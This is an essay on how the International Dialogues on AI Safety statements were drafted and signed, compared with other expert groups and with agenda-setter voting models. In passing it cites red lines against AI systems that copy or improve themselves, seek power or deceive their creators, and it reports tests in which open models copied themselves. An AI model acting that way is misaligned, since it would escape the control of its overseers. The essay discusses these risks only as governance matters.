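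Some people also attended without signing. The organisers list Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai. His laboratory co-hosted the meeting and two of its researchers signed, but he is not among the signatories. He might have disagreed with a clause, needed an approval that his staff did not, or preferred not to sign as a host. The newsletter AI Safety in China put UK government officials among the Beijing signatories, but none of the 24 people on the organisers' list is listed with a UK government post. Perhaps the officials took part and did not sign.

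The lists of signers are not fully reliable. The organisers' Venice list has 31 names and omits Zhang, one of the four conveners, whom FAR.AI includes. Their Ditchley list describes Karine Perset, an OECD official, as a professor at MIT, a title that seems to come from another signer's entry higher up. For Shanghai, Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that Hinton and 20 other experts signed, 21 in all, but the organisers' list has 32 names. Eleven people may have added their names after the meeting, or the reporter may have misread "more than 20".

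### How the red lines changed

The Ditchley statement called for shutting down an AI system and all its copies as soon as it crossed a red line, but it did not list the red lines. Russell had proposed something similar to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, when he called for a kill switch for AI systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers. Copying and cyberattacks then became two of the five red lines in Beijing. Russell is therefore a likely source of the idea, though anyone who had followed his testimony could have written the clause.

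The Beijing signers called their list of red lines non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at future meetings. In Venice they did not change it. They referred back to red lines "such as those defined in" the Beijing statement and said that scientists needed to build more consensus on the subject. They also proposed stricter checks for models that come close enough to a red line to cross an "early-warning threshold". For example, a model that can find and exploit a weakness in a bank's software but still needs a person to plan the theft has not crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, which covers autonomous attacks. Under the Venice scheme, its developer might already have to submit a safety case.

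Most of the Beijing red lines forbid abilities. The first is that no AI system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval, so a model that could do this would break the rule even if it never did. The Shanghai version is about behaviour. Concordia AI summarises its demand as "global verifiable behavioral red lines", and the organisers describe these as actions AI must never take. Under that wording, the same model would be in breach only once it acted.

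One possible reason for the change is that the old line had already been crossed. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves in tests. Pan attended the Shanghai meeting and signed the statement. The signers also described the danger as present, writing that "some AI systems today already demonstrate" the capability and propensity to undermine human control. Concordia AI notes that earlier IDAIS texts had placed such risks mostly in the future. Another possible reason is that outsiders can check a model's behaviour more easily than they can prove that it lacks an ability. Both reasons may have mattered.

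The London text uses the term "capability thresholds" and does not contain the words "red lines". Reaching a threshold would trigger testing and delay a release. Such a threshold is closer to Venice's early warning than to Beijing's prohibition, since developers may pass it once they have taken precautions. It is unknown whether somebody objected to "red lines" or the term just suited misuse less well than loss of control. By then the term was in use elsewhere. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a later public appeal, asks governments for "clear and verifiable red lines", which is close to the Shanghai wording.

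### Other borrowed wording

The demand for a third of research budgets can be traced more closely. It appears in both the Ditchley and Beijing statements, and in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper released in late October 2023, after the Ditchley meeting ended but before its statement came out. The paper calls on big technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Like the Ditchley statement, it also calls for model registration and incident reporting.

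All four IDAIS founders and Hadfield co-wrote that paper. They are five of the seven people who signed every statement from Ditchley to Shanghai, and they almost certainly came to Ditchley with views on the budget question. The order of publication doesn't show who borrowed from whom, because the authors must have been working on the paper before the meeting. But the figure clearly came from the founders' circle rather than from a discussion among strangers.

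The Venice statement called for "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending instead of a third. The people who had twice asked for a third presumably still wanted it, but the Venice group was larger and included more officials and former officials, so someone may have refused to agree to a number. Or the drafters may have thought that a number suited a demand on companies better than it suited the international funds they were now proposing.

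The statements also reflect Russell and Bengio's research interests. CHAI's stated aim is to steer AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". The Beijing statement allows developers to show that a model is safe through "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", a standard that no large language model met at the time and that most safety researchers would not have thought to mention. In CHAI's announcement of the Ditchley statement, Bengio said that developers should demonstrate safety before training and deploying their systems, and the statement has a clause to the same effect. The founders' influence on the content is fairly plain here. They could have exercised it by writing, speaking in the sessions, or having published so much that the staff knew what they would want.

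London's wording has a different origin. The London signers write that AI is "lowering the floor" for attackers and "raising the ceiling" on the damage they can do, and they warn of pathogens "more dangerous than anything found in nature". Yao had signed *Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences* (2025), a statement from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. It describes AI raising "the ceiling on what is possible" and helping to design pathogens "more dangerous than what is found in nature". A London drafter probably had that text, or one like it, to hand. But these phrases are common among people who work on the subject, and the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink had already written in 2023 that AI could raise the ceiling of harm from biological agents, so NTI's statement may not have been the original source.

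Overlaps like these are much better evidence of where an idea was circulating than of who wrote it down. One borrowing, however, can be traced to the organisers. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces the Venice statement in the Berggruen Institute's magazine. Where the signers refer to the Beijing red lines, Noema adds an explanation in square brackets about prohibiting AI systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". Those words come from the organisers' press summary of the Beijing statement, not from the statement itself.

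The summary is looser than the original. The Beijing signers objected to systems that "unduly" increase their own power, and to systems that consistently mislead people about whether they might cross another red line. In the summary, and now in Noema, these became seeking power and deceiving. The magazine's readers would take the simpler version to be what the scientists agreed on.

### Two languages

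Tsinghua AIR labels its English text of the London statement the original and its Chinese text the official Chinese translation, which is direct evidence that the working language was English. Nobody seems to have marked either version of the earlier statements as primary, but the English and Chinese texts of the Ditchley statement differ in ways that suggest the Chinese was also translated from English.

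| Statement | English | Chinese, rendered literally |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | AI "may pose" an existential risk in the coming decades | AI will pose an existential risk in the coming decades |
| Ditchley | Developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that systems will not cross red lines | Developers must prove this to regulators in order to get their approval |
| Ditchley | AI safety is a "global public good" | AI safety is a common interest of the whole world |
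| London | Countries should develop "domestic capacity" to evaluate models | Countries should develop independent, or self-reliant, capacity |
| London | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |

The first two Chinese sentences are stronger than the English ones. Chinese participants adjusting the text for readers at home would probably have softened it, so these differences look accidental. Elsewhere in the same paragraph the translator kept "may". The differences in the London figures, where the Chinese version gives a smaller dollar amount and a larger number of lives, also look accidental. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands, not by thousands, so a translator can easily be off by a factor of ten.

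Small errors of this kind suggest that the signers did not compare the two versions. Many of the Chinese signers work in English every day, and somebody would surely have noticed that the death toll was ten times higher in one of them. Probably the signers approved the English text and the organisers then had it translated. SAIF does publish in Chinese. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a report on the Venice meeting, is a reprint from SAIF's WeChat account. Its headline uses the standard economic term for "global public good", which the Ditchley translator had rendered as "common interest", so somebody had revised the vocabulary by then.

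The English and Chinese versions of a footnote in the London statement differ too much to be explained by a slip. In the English version, "non-state actors" include individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese version defines them as actors without government authorisation, who may be organised groups or individuals and whose motives include ideology and economic gain. A private company that hacks foreign targets under a government contract could count as a non-state actor under the English definition but would not under the Chinese one, because a government has authorised it.

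The difference matters because the signers' main recommendation is that states, particularly the United States and China, work together against this threat. Each government could read the text as excluding its own contractors or including the other's. Somebody may have wanted the narrower definition in Chinese. The translator may also have worked from an earlier English draft, and nobody updated the footnote after the English changed. If so, the Chinese version preserves the definition from that earlier draft.

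### What nobody has published

The public record does not contain a first draft of any of the five statements, a list of changes, or a rule for deciding which objections counted. It also does not show whether anyone refused to sign because of the wording. Even under the Chatham House Rule, SAIF could say, for example, that its staff or a committee of four wrote the first draft.

Other groups in the field do publish who wrote their documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which came out of a conference held a month after the London meeting, names the people who led the writing. It is longer and more technical than the Dialogues' statements, so there was more reason to name its writers. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang all sat on its steering committee.

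## How do other expert groups divide the writing, and what do they publish without full consensus?

IDAIS asks each signer to endorse a whole text. Many other expert groups ask for less, which makes their texts easier to produce but harder to interpret. The groups differ in who drafts the text, who has to approve it, who signs it, and how a reader can tell that somebody disagreed.

### A committee that speaks for itself

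Pugwash at first worked much like IDAIS. In July 1957, scientists from ten countries met for four days in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Pugwash's *Statement of International Meeting* (1957) lists names by country before the text.

The meetings soon grew. A letter from Pugwash (1959) reports that the September 1958 conference in Austria had seventy participants from twenty countries. The conference elected a Continuing Committee to organise further activities. At least three committee members, the physicist Victor Weisskopf and the Soviet academicians Skobeltsyn and Topchiev, were also on the 1957 list. Pugwash now had a standing group that could speak in its own name, although the letter mentions only its organising role.

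By 1981 the Pugwash leadership normally spoke in its own name. The Pugwash Newsletter (1981) explains that Pugwash mostly left statements with agreed wording to its Executive Committee, or to its Council at the big conferences, which issued them only when a public statement seemed called for. One or two participants would write a personal account of a meeting so that readers knew roughly what was discussed.

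The same newsletter suggests why. Its editors complained about the "frequently futile battle of words" when working groups drafted their reports at conferences, and they doubted that the problem could be fully solved. Having a committee write the public statement limits such arguments to a few people who know each other and will meet again. The working groups continued to write their own reports. For the 1990 conference at Egham, near London, the Pugwash Newsletter (1990) lists a Council statement and separate reports from eight working groups.

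Protecting participants was probably another reason. People could attend without answering for what Pugwash later published, which helped when critics at home attacked those who went. Pugwash has used the same approach for small workshops. Boutwell, in *Castellón de la Plana workshop on Intervention, Sovereignty and International Security*, wrote up a meeting of 20 people in May 2001 and noted that the report reflected only the rapporteur's views. Four months later Nall, in *Como workshop on Nuclear Stability and Missile Defenses*, took sole responsibility for a report on a missile defence meeting. The US government had just announced that it intended to move beyond the treaty limiting such defences. An adviser to that government could join the discussion without endorsing criticism of its policy.

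Pugwash still works this way. After its conference in Hiroshima in November 2025, the Council issued a statement calling the abolition of nuclear weapons "necessary, now more than ever". Pugwash (2025) presents this as the Council's view, so participants who think nuclear deterrence keeps the peace don't have to contest it. The leadership can also respond to events between conferences much faster than if it had to collect signatures from everyone at the last one. Pugwash's statements page includes a March 2026 statement on the US and Israeli attack on Iran.

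A Pugwash Council statement after a conference shows what the Council thinks, but a reader can't tell whether most of the participants agreed. The protection for participants is also imperfect. The 1990 newsletter lists them in the same issue as the Council's statement, and a hostile reader may not care about the difference between attending and signing.

### A memorandum for the negotiators

Participants can also do the writing themselves, for a much smaller readership. The Inter-Tajik Dialogue did this during the civil war that broke out in Tajikistan in 1992. It grew out of the Dartmouth Conference, a series of unofficial meetings between Americans and Soviets that began in 1960. Harold Saunders and Russian co-chairs brought together people from the opposing factions, first in Moscow in March 1993 and then every few months.

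The participants issued no joint memorandum for the first year. In March 1994, a month before UN-mediated talks between the government and the opposition began, they wrote one on how the negotiations might work. After that, sessions often ended with a joint memorandum, which went to the two sides and the UN mediators. Some participants also joined the official delegations, so a few delegates had helped write the memoranda their side received.

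These memoranda presented the participants' shared views. When the participants couldn't agree on something, they could leave it out and return to it at the next session, which is easier for a group that meets every few months than for one that meets once a year and wants press coverage. Because they were writing for negotiators, they could also include details of procedure that wouldn't interest most newspaper readers but matter a great deal to someone planning a negotiation.

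Outsiders have little evidence for judging what a private memorandum achieves. It puts no public pressure on anyone, and if its ideas appear in the official talks, people who attended both the talks and the Dialogue could have carried them in either direction. Saunders and his colleagues also wrote most of the detailed accounts of the Dialogue, and they had strong reasons to think well of the method.

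### What a contributor agrees to

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities lists far more names than any IDAIS statement, but being named on it means something different. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first conference, on 26 April 2025. An eight-member planning committee, which included Bengio, Russell and Zhang, prepared a consultation draft. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how the draft went to every participant and then went through several rounds of changes in response to written and in-person comments.

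The committee also built its draft from existing work. It combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the research on AI risks, with about a dozen research agendas, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants were therefore reacting to a selection of existing ideas, which is a sensible way to write a long technical document.

In 2026 the organisers divided the work differently. The Singapore AI Safety Institute names three lead writers and four other writing coordinators. It says the text went to a 14-member steering committee as well as to the participants for comment, so the committee had become more of a reviewer. Two of the lead writers, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, had also coordinated the writing in 2025. The third, Oskar Galeev, works for Concordia AI, so a Chinese organisation now took part in leading the writing.

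Both versions describe the contributors as conference participants. They speak as individuals, and their views aren't necessarily those of their employers. The text aims to capture "broad consensus", so a contributor may disagree with some of the recommendations.

This probably helps explain who is on the list. In 2026 it included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and officials from India's IT ministry and the EU AI Office. Many of them would struggle to get permission to sign a demand for new laws.

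The choice of subject also helps, because both documents cover technical research and leave out research on policy. People who disagree about whether governments should stop companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can still agree that researchers should find ways to make these models harder to misuse. The 2026 version comes closer to policy than the first. It has a part for policymakers, with priorities such as shared reporting of serious incidents and screening of DNA orders, and a contributor who came to discuss benchmarks may be less comfortable with those.

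The writers found a good way to avoid arguing over definitions. A table explains how the document uses terms such as "control" and "artificial general intelligence". In 2025 the writers added that they made "no claims whatsoever" that these definitions were better than others. Readers know what the words mean in this text, and contributors can still use them differently elsewhere. This loses much less information than replacing a disputed term with a vague one.

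Other disagreements are harder to see, because a reader can't tell whether 100 contributors supported a priority or 60 did while the rest kept quiet. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the organisers of the Singapore Conference on AI describe the first version as "a living document" open to further views. A critic can therefore hope to change the next edition, but the current one won't show that they objected. The process is fairly quick for its size. The 2026 meeting took place on 18–19 May, and the main report and a companion report on AI agents, together more than 90 pages, came out in July.

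### One person with the last word

The International AI Safety Report gives much more power to one person. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Under the rules in the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair chooses the writers, sets the scope and has the final say on wording. A panel of people nominated by governments and international organisations advises the chair but has no veto.

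Suppose one government's nominee thinks a paragraph exaggerates the risk from open-weight models. The secretariat collects the panel's comments, and the chair tries to find wording that everyone accepts. If that fails, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and the nominee can ask for a footnote or an appendix note recording the disagreement. A government can therefore make its objection visible but can't use it to delay the text. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a single delegation can delay a sentence for hours.

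The UK government wrote these rules for the first report and planned to review them before any later one. Its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, last updated in July 2025 during work on the second edition, still describes the option of noting dissent. In the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the chair has "ultimate responsibility", but the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the chair's leadership. The difference in wording would matter only if the chair and the writers disagreed. The 2024 rules would then favour the chair, while the newer wording is less clear about who would decide.

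More than 30 people wrote the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then companies, civil society organisations, senior advisers and the panel read a combined draft. The writers used their comments "where appropriate". The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. Bengio is responsible for the report without necessarily agreeing with every sentence, which is odd but reasonable for someone summarising other people's research.

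In July 2025, the UK government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* had entries for 30 countries and three international organisations. The American nominee was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The report published in February 2026 lists all of them except the United States. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. It is not clear whether the US government objected to the content or wanted less to do with international agreements.

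If every government had needed to approve the text, the United States could have blocked it or bargained over it. Instead, the report came out without the United States' name on it, in time for the AI summit in Delhi that month. It lost some authority as a result, since most of the leading AI companies are American. Readers also learned very little from the missing name, whereas a footnote could have listed the findings the US government disputed.

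The other governments' support is also easy to overstate. The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls the report "backed by 29 national governments", which matches the number of countries on the list. But Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy, so the report is not those governments' agreed position.

This is the slowest of these forms. Planning for the second edition began in February 2025, a year before publication, and the writers published two shorter updates in between because the field was changing quickly. In return, readers get a document that many specialists have checked and that names its writers.

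But they should not count its agreement with other documents as independent confirmation. The Singapore Consensus draws on the Safety Report, and Casper, Mindermann and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI worked on both. Russell, Yao and Zhang, who founded IDAIS with Bengio, are among the report's senior advisers. If all three projects recommend the same thing, the recommendations may come from many of the same people.

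### A readout that nobody endorses in full

A group can publish without full consensus by issuing a readout. On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean non-profit that works on AI testing, held a closed workshop in Singapore for just over 20 researchers and professionals. Concordia AI published a summary under the Chatham House Rule, cautioning that it "reflects some common views" and that readers should not take it as the participants' endorsement of the whole summary.

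The readout's wording hints at who agreed with what. "The participants recognized" an urgent need for a shared understanding of AI risks, which suggests that nearly everyone did. Only "some participants" called for early warning systems that would include joint testing of models. The group reached no consensus on restricting what models know about biology, since that could also hold back useful research. The readout mentions lists of vetted users as one possible solution.

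The readout does not attribute most of its recommendations to anyone. For example, it gives no source for the views that formal testing standards may be premature and that AI companies should set thresholds that trigger extra safety measures. All the participants may have agreed with both points, or a note-taker may have recorded what one confident speaker said. The warning applies equally to every sentence, so it also weakens the points on which everyone agreed. The hosts could easily have fixed this by marking each recommendation as having general, majority or individual support.

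For participants, this is one of the safest ways to publish. They don't have to read a final draft, defend it to an employer or explain why they refused to sign. The hosts can publish once they have edited their notes, unless they have promised to show them to people first. But an official who reads the result learns mainly that two respectable organisations thought the ideas worth recording.

### Two sides, two texts

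The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, covering some of the most sensitive subjects in the field, including autonomous weapons and nuclear command. For more than four years the two teams deliberately kept a low profile, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

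That commentary made some of the agreements public a few weeks before the first official US-China talks on AI, in May 2024. The two teams agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, that weapons using AI should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and that their use should comply with international law. The commentary lists no disagreements, although the teams certainly discussed some. At a Brookings event (2025), a speaker said the dialogue examined both "consensus and dissents" on the limits of military AI. There is no public list of what the two sides rejected or who opposed it.

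The teams also found that they lacked shared definitions, which made it hard to know exactly what the other side thought. Each side wrote its own glossary rather than negotiating a joint one. Brookings published the American version, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, in August 2024, with nine more terms added in March 2025 and another in January 2026. The US experts took definitions from government publications where they could, but stressed that none of them was official.

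Writing definitions in parallel was quick once the teams had chosen the terms. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that at a meeting in Munich on 13–14 February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms and then each defined nine of them. Both had published their definitions by 22 March. Negotiating nine common definitions in two languages would surely have taken longer.

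The definitions show that people can use the same term to mean different things. In the American glossary, an existential risk is the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of the world's population, or that makes at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, even if only for a time. Many researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. A week-long worldwide power failure might meet the American definition, but not the narrower one. Two people could therefore sign a statement about "existential risk" and mean different things by it, as the signers at Ditchley Park may have done.

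China Daily quoted Dong Ting of Tsinghua as saying that the glossary exercise was also about "understanding why we define things differently". The same article reported that Colin Kahl, a former US defence official who takes part in the dialogue, had called a "shared glossary" one of its key outcomes. Dong's account is better, because Kahl's phrase makes the glossary sound like a joint text.

Members of the two delegations have also published together, each signing a separate part. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson suggests that governments could decide which causes of an AI-related military crisis to tackle first by ranking them by risk, by the number of foreseeable scenarios or by how soon the technology will be ready for use. Kahl replies with a list of practical measures, including a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command.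 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would combine Sisson's methods, starting with technology close to deployment and watching the rest. Sun also argues that conventional and nuclear delivery systems are often technically impossible to tell apart, so governments should concentrate on working out what the other side is doing during a crisis.

A reader of this exchange can see who supports each idea. A joint statement might have reduced Sun's doubts about separating the two kinds of system to a phrase such as "where feasible". But nobody can call Kahl's pledge a US-Chinese proposal, because only Kahl signed that part, so the pledge has the authority of one well-informed American.

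Writing separately also lets experts make criticisms that the other side would never sign. In June 2026 researchers at CISS published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of individually signed essays. In it, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that cooperation on AI safety requires "a shift in mindset" in Washington. An American co-author would have wanted to cut that line or add a similar one about Beijing.

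By then the dialogue had held 14 rounds. Ryan Hass of Brookings said in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) that progress had been "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others achieving a lot. A group required to issue a consensus statement after every round would have had to find something to announce even after the unproductive ones. In the same conversation R. David Edelman, another American participant, said that Track II lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". This arrangement also means that the public has to take the dialogue's value on trust for long periods.

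Confidential talks can still produce a joint text. The China-U.S. Green Fund and an American non-profit, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, run a Track II dialogue on the digital economy that also meets off the record. After its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, it issued a joint text, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), with a list of both delegations. The subject was difficult, since the discussions covered semiconductors. Brookings and Tsinghua could presumably have tried to write a joint text too, but one about nuclear command might have been harder for the participants to defend at home.

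### The arrangements side by side

| Text | Who drafts | Who must approve | Who signs | How disagreement shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash Council statement | The Council | The Council | The Council, which doesn't bind participants | Participants' objections don't appear in the statement |
| Pugwash workshop report | The rapporteur | The rapporteur | The rapporteur | The rapporteur decides how to describe it |
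| Inter-Tajik memorandum | The participants | The participants | The participants as a group | They leave the point out or return to it at a later session |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Lead writers and coordinators | The organisers, after comments from participants; they describe no vote | Nobody, but the text names contributors | Mostly hidden behind "broad consensus" |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair's writing team | The chair | The chair takes responsibility and the text names the writers | Panel members can ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix |
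| Concordia AI readout | The hosts, as far as a reader can tell | The hosts | No participant | Phrases such as "some participants", with no names |
| Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries | A team on each side | Each team approves its own | Each team answers for its own | Readers can compare the two versions |
| Brookings and Tsinghua essays | Individual participants | Each author | Each author | Authors disagree under their own names |

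## How much can the drafter shape the result?

A model of school budget votes gives a rough idea of how much a drafter can shape a joint statement. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. If residents reject it, a fixed fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no money at all. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modeled such votes in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They called the officials the agenda setter because residents can vote only on what the officials propose. Residents who want a modest budget will approve a large one if the alternative is a closed school, so officials who like spending can get far more than most residents would choose.

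### A draft that nobody can amend

Suppose the strictness of a statement on AI runs from 0 to 100, and having no statement counts as 0. One participant's ideal text is at 30, and the drafter's is at 80. Each judges a text only by its distance from their ideal.

If the draft is final, the participant's only alternative is no statement, which is 30 points below what she wants. She will therefore accept a text up to 30 points above what she wants, so anything up to 60. (At exactly 60 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that such a voter says yes.) A drafter who knows this writes a text at 60, and the participant willingly signs a statement twice as strict as she would have liked.

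Now suppose that leaving without a text is as good for her as a text at 20, perhaps because the hosts have promised to publish a decent readout anyway. Leaving is then only 10 points from her favourite, so she will refuse anything above 40, and the drafter has lost 20 points. But if journalists are waiting outside and going home with nothing would be embarrassing, leaving might be as bad as a text at minus 10, and she would sign anything up to 70.

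The convener can strengthen or weaken the drafter's influence before drafting begins. In Beijing, the scientists met senior officials on the second day, and it would have been awkward to arrive without a statement. A convener who worries that the drafter will have too much influence can agree with participants in advance on a respectable alternative to a joint statement, such as a chair's summary.

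Romer and Rosenthal reached a similar conclusion about a bill before the US Congress in 1976, which would have required federal programmes to be reviewed every five years, starting from a budget of zero. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it might raise spending, because legislators who feared losing a valued programme would approve a bigger budget than they wanted. By the same logic, a drafter probably has most leverage at the first meeting of a series, because at later meetings participants who like the previous statement can let it stand.

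### Amendments and vetoes

If the participant can rewrite the draft and the drafter can only accept or refuse, the participant has the advantage. She moves the text to 30, and the drafter accepts because that is 50 points from the drafter's preferred position, while having no text is 80 points from it. If both can keep revising, whoever makes the last change before time runs out has the advantage. In practice this is often the person whose staff are typing up the final version.

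With more participants, the decision rule matters a lot. Say there are five, whose favourites are 10, 30, 40, 50 and 70, and no text still counts as 0. Each will accept a text up to twice as strict as their favourite. If they can all propose amendments and a majority decides, the result is 40, the middle favourite, because at least three of the five prefer it to any given alternative. If they must vote on a single final draft, the drafter can propose 80 and win with the votes of the three strictest. If all five have to agree, nothing above 20 will pass.

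Joint statements usually don't follow any of these rules exactly. Nobody votes, and the convener can publish without the names of people who refuse to sign. So the drafter chooses how many signatures to give up for a stricter text.

| Text | Who signs | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | All five | Nobody |
| 60 | Four | The person at 10 |
| 80 | Three | The people at 10 and 30 |

Whether the drafter changes the text to keep the most reluctant participant's signature depends on how prominent that person is. In a dialogue between rival states, a statement signed by only one side is nearly worthless, so the most reluctant prominent people on each side have close to a veto.

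A unanimity rule can also protect the drafter's text. If the draft is at 20 and the group will change it only if everyone agrees, it stays at 20, because the person at 10 wants it lower and the other four want it higher. A draft that started at 12 would have stayed at 12 for the same reason. A participant who hears that the meeting works by consensus should therefore ask whether consensus is needed to adopt the text or to change it.

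*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which an agenda setter makes one proposal after another, and each proposal that passes becomes the new fallback. The paper proves that across a wide range of problems, including dividing up money, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback is.

If voters are short-sighted, the setter can take almost all the money in three rounds. Suppose three districts have 30 each. She first offers two of them 35 each and the third nothing. The two outvote the third, and she keeps 20. She then offers 36 to one of those two, nothing to the other, and 1 to the district that has nothing. The two districts that gain vote for this, and she has 53. In the third round she offers 2 to the district that has 1, 1 to the district that has nothing, and nothing to the district that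 has 36, which brings her to 87. Ali and colleagues showed that voters who look ahead can't stop her either.

A dialogue in which everyone has to sign is safe from this because every step makes somebody worse off, and that person can refuse. The rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed also helps, since an approved paragraph doesn't become the new fallback. But tired participants often treat an approved paragraph as closed, which gives a drafter who makes several small changes in a row some of the setter's advantage.

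### What the model leaves out

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, admits that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Predicting a result requires knowing what the setter and the voters want, the rules, how far ahead people look, and who knows what. A workshop is designed to change some of these while it is under way.

A drafter seldom knows where a participant's limit lies. Suppose the drafter wants 80 and thinks the limit is equally likely to be 40 or 60. A text at 60 is equally likely to pass, 20 points from what the drafter wants, or to fail and leave no statement, which is 80 points away. The average distance is 50. A text at 40 is certain to pass and is only 40 points away, so the drafter does better to propose 40, even if the participant would have signed at 60. Participants therefore protect themselves by keeping quiet about their limits. The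 one-text procedure, in which the drafter asks each side what it needs, has a drawback that its supporters rarely mention, because the drafter also learns from honest answers how far each side can be pushed.

Participants may be equally unsure what the drafter wants. Lupia (1992) studied referendums in which voters don't know what the agenda setter wants but can take cues from credible endorsements. Something similar probably happens when a Chinese professor receives an English draft from a Western non-profit and has an evening to decide whether to sign. The professor may learn more from whether Andrew Yao has already agreed to it than from a close reading. If so, the IDAIS founders can influence other signers without drafting any of the text.

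The most serious problem is that people change their minds. A participant who wanted 30 on Monday may want 50 on Wednesday because somebody showed her a convincing experiment. If the final text is at 50, she has got what she wants, and the drafter has gained nothing from writing it. But an outsider who knew only her earlier views and the finished statement would think somebody had pressured her.

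Romer and Rosenthal also left out deals across issues, and they modelled a single vote. A real participant can accept stricter wording on audits in return for a softer line on open-weight models. Participants also meet again. One who feels pushed to her limit may sign this time and decline the next invitation, so a convener planning another meeting has good reason to stop short of 60.

### Chairs with interests of their own

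Governments have long faced this problem, because a negotiation needs a chair, who may also want something from it. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) explains why they accept this. When many states negotiate, the agenda becomes overcrowded. Each state also hides what it would accept, so talks can fail even when a deal exists that would suit everyone. States therefore tell the chair their limits in private and let the chair write a single text.

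The chair then has much of the information that the setter model assumes. Chairs also choose the order of business, decide who speaks and sum up the results. If all the parties would accept anything between 20 and 40, a chair who wants 80 can write 40 and a chair who wants 10 can write 20. Each chair has helped the parties reach an agreement they might not have reached alone, while moving it toward the result the chair prefers.

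Tallberg tested the theory mainly on the European Union, where governments took turns chairing the Council of Ministers for six months each. Many experts thought the job carried little influence. Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the Council's legal service, called it "responsabilité sans pouvoir", responsibility without power. Tallberg disagrees in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, based on six negotiations between 1999 and 2002 under German, Finnish, French, Swedish and Danish chairs. These include a directive on recycling cars, a reform of the EU's budget, new transparency rules and the enlargement of the Union. For each, Tallberg asked whether the result would have been the same if a government with different preferences had been in the chair. Tallberg concluded that the chair made agreement easier and tilted the result towards its own interests.

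Tallberg's *The Power of the Presidency* also examines the French case, which shows how hard this is to prove. France chaired the talks on reforming the EU's treaties in 2000 and kept as many Council votes as Germany, which had over 20 million more people. The two countries had had equal votes since the 1950s, and France would have fought to keep them equal even if another country had been chair, so the result may not be due to France's role as chair.

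Tallberg chose governments with strong and fairly extreme preferences. This makes influence easier to trace, and extreme results are harder for a chair to get, so the cases are a demanding test. They are good evidence that a determined chair can shift an outcome, but much weaker evidence of how often chairs do so, since many chairs have no strong view on most of what they handle.

The theory also describes what limits a chair's influence. If everyone has to agree, the chair has fewer possible deals to choose from. States that elect a chair can pick someone with moderate or weak views, or appoint co-chairs who monitor each other. IDAIS has something like co-chairs, since two of its four founders work in China and two in the West. States that take turns are more relaxed about the chair's influence, because each expects to hold the position eventually. That doesn't apply to a dialogue with a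 permanent convener.

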